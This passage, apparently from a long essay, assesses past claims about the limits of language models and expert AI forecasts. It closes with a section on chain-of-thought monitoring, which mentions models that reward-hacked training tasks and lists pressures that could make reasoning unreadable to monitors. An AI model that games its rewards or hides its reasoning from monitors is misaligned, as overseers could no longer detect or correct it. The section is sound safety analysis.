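With three targets under 4, 2 and 3 blocks, that comes to 18 + 4 = 22 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 targets, but it sometimes failed on problems of that size.

The abstract's claim of "near-perfect precision" is generous. In the set where the number of targets grows, about 58% of the plans were valid, and the models found a shortest plan for only 21% of the problems. That rate fell to 10% when two targets shared a tower. The conventional planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

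*PlanBench-XL* (June 2026) tests a separate skill, planning with a large collection of software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% and GPT-5.4 52%, while two small open models scored zero.

The 2024 claim does not cover reasoning models, because a footnote in the paper excluded step-by-step training before o1 existed. The claim still stands for models without such training. But the paper's title omits the claim's qualifications, and if GPT-5 counts as an LLM, it refutes the unqualified statement "LLMs can't plan."

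### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and symmetry, so a solver shouldn't need much specific training. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop opened a competition with a grand prize, later $600,000, for a program that scored at least 85%.

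Chollet argued that language models mostly reapply patterns memorised in training, and that making them larger would not enable them to handle unfamiliar problems. Results on his ARC-AGI benchmark fitted this view at the time, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to change.

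The scores were expensive to produce. The cheaper mode cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles (Willison, 2024), or about $17 each. It used six samples per puzzle. The expensive mode used 1,024, which at the same rate would have cost nearly $2,900 a puzzle. Both figures may be too low, since OpenAI had not yet set its prices. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* later estimated the cost of the cheaper mode at around $200 a puzzle.

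OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Still, most of the improvement over GPT-4o appeared in the lower-compute mode, and using 172 times as much computing power added only 12 points. Chollet's claim was about scaling, but o3 also differed from GPT-4o in its training and in how much it wrote before answering, so its result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Chollet still told people to revise their expectations, although the change of method gave him a sound excuse not to.

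The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored 0% on it, and o3 scored an estimated 4% in a low-computation setting. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends extra computation on each problem. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, while the leading models at the time scored below 1%. Developers have released several stronger models since, so that score may not reflect what today's systems can do.

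"AI fails at ARC" can seem true for years even as the test changes, so claims about the benchmark need to specify the version.

### Multiplication and the proofs of 2026

*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* presented MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer. A calculator's accuracy doesn't fall in this way, because it follows a procedure for multiplying. In October 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus inferred that MathGLM was generalising from similar examples and had never learned the procedure (Marcus 2023, *Math is hard*). He wrote that a hybrid might work, but "LLMs on their own remain stuck".

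MathGLM had learned to calculate step by step, so Marcus, unlike the planning researchers, can't say that a model falls outside his claim because it writes out steps. His claim exempts only hybrids.

The direct test is to have a model multiply longer and longer numbers without tools. When the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tried this in September 2024, GPT-4o did poorly beyond four digits by four digits, while o1 handled up to about nine by nine. Reasoning training raised the limit considerably, but o1's accuracy still fell as the numbers grew, as MathGLM's had.

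In October 2026 the argument moved to research mathematics, when OpenAI released papers by an unreleased model covering 372 problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discussed the slightly faster algorithms in these papers for multiplying huge integers and for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Later that month, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had relied for years on this hypothesis, which held that any method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT must take exponentially longer as the number of variables grows.

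The day after the first release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to interpret the results. He listed the procedure, architecture, training data and failure rate as unknown. He also asked whether the model had written each proof in one go or had worked back and forth with Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check the answers.

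Marcus's objection affects how his 2023 claim should be scored, but not the mathematics, because a proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. If a language model wrote the proofs unaided, they are strong evidence against the idea that such models never get past similarity. If Lean rejected failed attempts while the model worked, the system was a hybrid, which Marcus had exempted. If developers used Lean only to generate training data, people will disagree about whether the finished model is "pure". Scoring the claim requires knowing both the outcome and whether the system was a pure language model, and OpenAI had published only the outcome.

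Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, later reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This implies that it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, which answers one of Marcus's questions. The architecture and training remained secret, so what OpenAI has published cannot settle Marcus's claim. The secrecy leaves open only predictions that depended on what kind of system was used. An unconditional prediction that AI would not produce new mathematics was wrong, whatever the system contains.

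### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, Apple researchers claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) to have found a limit in reasoning models. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and a simulator checked every move. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

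The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary models that share the same underlying network. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3, the ordinary model it was built on. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As puzzles neared the size at which they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers suggested that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

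Critics, among them Alex Lawsen, found two faults in the design. First, the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at roughly ten tokens a move is several times that limit. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and with a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot all cross. Failures on those cases therefore don't count against the models.

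In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that the failures started on much smaller puzzles, at seven or eight disks and at three pairs, where the crossing takes 11 moves. Their main finding still holds after the corrections, although part of the original experiment was broken.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because, they argue, accuracy would decline gradually if a model were really reasoning step by step.

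The paper's own formula undermines this test. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes L moves with probability pᴸ. At 99.9% per move, it would solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, with ten disks 36% and with twelve disks 2%. A model that applied the right method with a small, constant error rate would therefore also seem to collapse as disks were added.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the Apple results, though. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40, which implies about 97.5% accuracy per move. At that rate a model would finish five disks less than half of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did, so something besides chance errors went wrong as the towers grew. Claude also made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river crossing. The Apple researchers think its training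 data may have included few large river-crossing puzzles.

In the planning tests of Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools, so long solutions are not in themselves a barrier. This is evidence against the Apple researchers' wider claim about a fundamental barrier for current approaches. But that claim can't be decided, because they never said how large a puzzle a model would have to solve to prove them wrong, and "current approaches" is as vague here as it was in the AAAI survey. Their measurements still hold for the models of early 2025.

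### Limits on a single pass

Some critics have tried to prove that language models must fail at hard tasks. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) starts with the number of operations in one pass through the network. A transformer performs on the order of N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the tokens mean. One small Llama model performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is about renewable energy or contains an equation.

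Some tasks take more steps than that. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and listing every string of k zeros and ones takes at least 2ᵏ. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a proof in 1965 that some problems solvable in a given amount of time can't be solved in much less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given a task of n³ steps or more "will unavoidably hallucinate".

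The conclusion follows for a model that must answer in one pass. But when a model writes out its working, it makes a new pass for every token, and each pass takes in what it has written so far. The Llama model performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, so if it writes 10,000 tokens of working in response to the same 17-token prompt, it performs at least 64 trillion. The bound applies to each step but doesn't limit the number of steps. A computer processor also does a small, fixed amount of work in each cycle, and it can multiply large matrices by running for many cycles.

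Written steps also help with tasks in which each stage depends on the one before. Suppose someone shuffles five cups and gives the model a list of the swaps. To work out the final order in a single pass, the network has to track every swap within its fixed number of layers, and complexity theorists expect that no such network can do this for lists of every length. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the last written order. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

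Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they describe. They argue that each step still uses the same limited amount of computation, but this doesn't matter when the steps are easy. Their argument that models run out of tokens is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write at most 65,536 tokens of reasoning in the planning tests, and a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes over a million moves. They also give the example of checking a route through 20 cities against all of the roughly 10¹⁷ alternatives. An ordinary computer couldn't do this by brute force in practice either.

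Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The models Apple tested failed on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi even though they had enough room to write out the solution and the prompt included the method.

### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

OpenAI has suggested that o1 starts a new line of technology, but has also called it a large language model. It explained the name o1 by saying that it was "resetting the counter back to 1". Its launch page, which *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) quotes in its references, introduced "a new large language model trained with reinforcement learning".

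Valmeekam and colleagues argued for a new category, the "large reasoning model", and called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". OpenAI had kept the details secret, so they could only guess that o1 had an extra phase of reinforcement learning and a procedure that varies the effort with the problem. They compared such a system to AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves on a board. On this view, findings about either GPT-4 or o1 don't carry over to the other.

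The opposing view is that the underlying technology hasn't changed. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes reasoning models as still based on LLMs, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, defines a large language model as a transformer that is trained on a large body of text and used through ordinary language, and he counts o3 as one. DeepSeek's R1 strengthened this view by matching o1 with the same underlying network as V3, which showed that reasoning at length did not require a new architecture.

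Fodor argues that high benchmark scores don't show general competence. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on one set of physics questions fell from 65% to 26% when the testers generated new ones. But Fodor counts o3 as a language model, so he has to explain its successes and can't attribute them to some other technology.

Both sides can be right, because a reasoning model is a language model by architecture but belongs to a new paradigm by training and manner of use. How to score an old claim depends on which of these its argument relied on. The planning researchers' argument assumed a fixed amount of computation before an answer, and a model that writes out its working avoids that limit. Marcus's argument assumed that a network trained on examples learns similarity instead of procedures, and extra training on worked problems doesn't obviously avoid that. o1 can therefore void the planning claim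 and still be a fair test of Marcus's.

Tools also make these claims harder to judge. Shojaee and colleagues kept tools out of their experiment to test the model's own reasoning. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out something important for a buyer or a safety evaluator, who needs to know what the whole product can do. Some critics also exempted systems with tools from their claims. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended combining a language model with a plan checker, and in the group's earlier tests such a combination had solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems. A tool-using system that plans well is therefore consistent with what they said.

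Marcus stated his condition more exactly before OpenAI released GPT-4, when he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he would quickly find many reasoning failures in it, "assuming that is basically the same architecture but with more data". Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected those failures too. The condition was clear enough for a referee to apply, but the bet would not have tested where the two men disagreed.

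### Limits that have lasted

Some weaknesses have persisted despite changes in training. For example, models are still affected by wording that shouldn't matter. In the planning tests of Corrêa and colleagues, disguising the words cut the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loss is shrinking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved fewer of the disguised problems even though it wrote much more reasoning on them.

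Utsho and colleagues found that gains in one family of puzzles did not extend to the others, so a model's success at Blocksworld is weak evidence about how it will do at Sudoku. They also found that longer reasoning did not reliably make answers more correct.

Conventional planners still use far less computing power than language models, and some guarantee a correct or shortest plan when they finish. Language models offer no such guarantee, so someone still has to check their plans with a separate program.

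| Claim | Condition | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot plan (2024) | The model works alone, without step-by-step training | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Void for reasoning models; still standing for the rest |
| Larger language models will not solve unfamiliar puzzles (2024) | Developers only scale up | Reasoning training and far more computation per puzzle | Void |
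| Language models alone never master multiplication (2023) | No hybrid with symbolic software | An undisclosed system proved new theorems | Undecidable |
| Reasoning models face fundamental barriers (2025) | "Current approaches" | Newer models solved much longer problems | Undecidable; the measured failures stand |
| Language models cannot do tasks above a certain complexity (2025) | The model answers in one pass | Models write intermediate steps | Upheld for one pass; void for models that write steps |

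## Have experts revised their forecasts enough when methods changed?

The claims in the previous sections are well known partly because of how they turned out, so they are a poor sample of what experts believed. Surveys and forecasting tournaments provide a better sample because their organisers ask many people fixed questions and keep the answers regardless of the outcome. Judging whether experts revised their forecasts enough also requires knowing how much the new methods changed the pace of progress, which is hard to measure.

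### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey. It had 2,778 respondents who had published at one or more of six leading venues in the previous year, about four times as many respondents as in 2022, when AI Impacts drew on only two of those venues. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

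Between 2016 and 2022, the year in which the average probability reaches 50% moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 average, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

These surveys are the best evidence that experts react late. The change to scaled pretraining, around 2020, fell between the first two surveys, and the forecast hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 in which the 50% date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, among a small group who had also answered in 2016, although the change was not statistically significant. The large shift toward earlier dates came only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made clear what pretraining could do. Still, it was reasonable in 2020 to doubt that a text predictor would become a useful assistant, and the training on human feedback that helped make it one was still new in 2022.

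The exact size of the shift doesn't mean much, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. The other half gave years for set probabilities, and theirs was 17 years away. This twofold difference suggests that respondents didn't have firm views about the date. Wording can't explain the shift itself, though, since even 34 years is less than the combined figure of 37 from the year before. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, down from 2164. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

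Some of the narrower forecasts have since turned out far too slow. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes one of them as among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. A 50% chance by 2045 leaves some probability for 2026, so one early arrival is not decisive. But it still counts against the forecast, because the question assumed no particular method.

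The 2023 survey took place about a year before OpenAI released o1, so it can't show how researchers responded to reasoning models.

### A tournament and a standing panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) answered up to 172 questions. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

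| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were not independent, so multiplying the forecasts would understate the chance of all four happening, giving about 1 in 32,000 from the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 from the experts'. Someone who underestimated language models in general would have been surprised four times by one mistake, so the table contains much less evidence than four separate misses would.

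The Olympiad question also exaggerates the error. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve early and be counted only if AI did well. For the benchmark questions, they predicted the best score by a set date, so those questions would have resolved however well AI did. On those three questions alone, the averages are 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters, which is still low.

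General caution about technology doesn't explain the errors, because the same people were too hopeful about clean energy. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit such a rule.

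The tournament shows how wrong people were in 2022 but not how well they revised afterwards, because its organisers didn't ask them the same questions again after each new development. A panel that is surveyed repeatedly can show how experts revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched one in November 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends questions roughly every month to 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. LEAP started 14 months after o1, so it has no forecasts from before reasoning models, but it should be more useful the next time methods change.

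### How much the pace of progress changed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR runs the model on tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of successive leading models lie close to a straight line, and the slope gives the time the horizon takes to double.

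In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and fitted the line again.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

These figures don't establish when the trend changed. METR refits the trend from later starting dates, and each later start leaves fewer models. The 95% interval for 2023 onwards runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196, but METR gives no interval for 2024 onwards. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line became steeper although neither model had changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks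 longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

The time-horizon scale may have produced part of the apparent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Progress would therefore have looked fast in those two years even if it had not sped up. But growth stayed fast after that. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 113 days.

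Other checks support the trend more strongly than they support the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remained untested.

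Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, on this index and three other measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to see whether a different curve then predicted best.

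On three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no tools, but it also has little data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch's researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise rate.

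The date of the acceleration is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. In a separate analysis of the best score at each date across all models, it estimated that progress accelerated in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024, so if the April date is right, something else started the acceleration, although reasoning models may have sustained it. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024, which fits the release of o1 better.

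Comparing two models with the same underlying network, such as DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, avoids some of these problems. In Epoch's data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released a month later, scores 139.7, and the 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, reasoning training added about a year of progress. The comparison doesn't depend on where anyone draws a trend line, but it covers only one pair of models from one company.

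Reasoning models came with faster progress, by between 40% and 200% depending on the measure. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so it is a weak guide to other kinds of work.

### Three published revisions

A large group of experts finished writing the International AI Safety Report for governments in early December 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3. In a note added before publication in January 2025, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote that o3 had done much better than earlier models on hard tests, including an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took this as a sign that progress might stay fast or speed up, but warned that there was no public information about how o3 would handle open-ended work. Bengio responded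 within weeks, while the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had taken years, but he gave no new probability. The rest of the report still described the field as it had been before o3, and readers had to work out for themselves which passages the note affected.

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes numerical forecasts for milestones such as the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected it in 2027, unless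 developers deliberately slowed down.

The main reason was an investigation METR had carried out at Anthropic, described in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That implies that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues had previously given at most a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

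A model's builders have good reason to doubt it when something happens that it gave a 4% chance. But the observation in this case was itself an estimate that included a guess. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the low end, AI's share would be too small to be surprising. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on the recent pace of progress at Anthropic or on the company's own figures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The forecasters said they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors.

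In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten solutions, Gowers opened a post by addressing anyone who might read it "in the distant future (a month from now, say)". He expected the abilities of language models to keep changing rapidly, and thought his remarks would soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August. He also revised his expectations about a problem in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics. One of the ten results concerned this problem, which he had not necessarily expected anyone to solve in his lifetime.

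Gowers thought that language models were not yet better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because models are so fast that, if they were, there would have been "much more of a flood of results". Two months later, OpenAI released papers covering 372 problems. These results don't prove that models now surpass mathematicians at everything, since models could produce many results while still being weak in some areas. But Gowers's evidence was the lack of a flood, so a reader who knows when he wrote can see that this argument no longer holds.

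### Do experts update too slowly?

A forecaster who has used all the available evidence can't predict the direction of her next revision, because she would already have made the change. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that she is updating too slowly. The AI Impacts dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047 fit this pattern, but they come from only three surveys of different people. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a clearer case. Her 2020 Bio Anchors report centred on the 2050s for AGI, and by 2022 she had moved to 2040. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest METR time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. That estimate was weak evidence, with an interval from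 5 to 66 hours, so she updated quickly at least this time.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They calculated that at 65%, AI would take over AI research between late 2027 and mid-2029. Two months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

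Other forecasts of fast progress also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. By METR's estimate, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later. Failures like these get less attention than those of sceptics, because it makes a good story when AI does something a sceptic said it never would, while a forecast that comes true late tends to be forgotten.

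Greenblatt was forecasting a few months ahead and AI Impacts' respondents several decades, so the respondents could miss by much more. Their errors therefore don't show that sceptics generally miss by more than optimists. Simon was also an optimist, and his ten-year chess prediction was thirty years too early.

Forecasters who rely on benchmark scores may also revise too far. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is likely because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark. If it is anywhere near that large, forecasters can underestimate the next benchmark score and still overestimate what it means for real work. METR's own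 staff are cautious about their measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

None of these surveys separates forecasts about current methods from forecasts about new ones. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume only that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who answered 2060 in 2022 may have thought that language models would stall and a replacement would take decades, or that existing methods would succeed slowly. People with these two views should have reacted differently to o1, but the answers don't show how many respondents held each view. The AAAI survey included a question about current approaches, but without a date, so it doesn't show this either.

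Bio Anchors is unusual because Cotra wrote down each of her assumptions, so readers can find the one that failed. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and how soon developers could afford it. Her measure, effective compute, is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithms. Based on one paper about image recognition, Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, which compounds over five years to about 140,000 instead of 600. With the corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

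Cotra's forecast missed by about twenty years. On this account, she correctly assumed that existing methods would keep working but misjudged the speed of progress. A condition such as "if developers keep scaling deep learning" would not have voided the forecast, because her date failed without a new paradigm. According to the blog, the change to reasoning models in 2024 was real but too small to explain much of the error. That depends on what counts as a change of method, since a 200% annual gain in efficiency itself comes from many new techniques. Even so, the case weakens the inference that experts go wrong because they fail to anticipate new methods.

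## Does the assumption that models reason in readable text still hold?

Readers could find the error in Cotra's forecast because she had written down its assumptions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues did the same for a reassuring claim about safety. They argued that people could oversee reasoning models by reading their chains of thought, and listed the developments that might stop this from working. Fourteen months later, one of those developments reportedly appeared in OpenAI's leading model.

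The authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), among other places. They had in mind an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action or look more closely. This had already worked in research, where models that exploited flaws in their training tasks had often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

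Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why the method works. The first, necessity, is that a model can't finish hard tasks without writing its reasoning down. The second, propensity, is that it often writes its reasoning down on easier tasks anyway. They thought propensity was less robust because training can easily change a habit, while the need to write comes from the architecture.

### Why long reasoning had to pass through text

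Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it computed for the current token and earlier ones. A result that appears near the top of the stack can't return to the lower layers for more processing unless the model writes it as a token, which then becomes part of its input. Any chain of steps too long for one pass through the layers therefore has to go through the text.

That explains why some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not why people can understand it. A model could in principle use tokens to mean something other than what people mean by them. Korbak and colleagues thought current models mostly didn't, because pretraining on human writing had taught them to use words as people do. So their assumption depended partly on the architecture and partly on training.

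They named four developments that could undermine it:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning legible, and earlier experiments had produced drift away from ordinary English.
- **Direct supervision of the reasoning.** If developers reward or penalise what a model writes while thinking, the text may stop reflecting how it reaches its decisions.
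- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning.
- **New architectures.** Some experimental models pass internal states back to themselves without turning them into words.

Other safety plans soon came to depend on models reasoning in readable text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that leading systems "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". It also calls for tests of what models can do without writing anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that technical and commercial pressures could make models' reasoning unreadable.

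### Opaque serial depth

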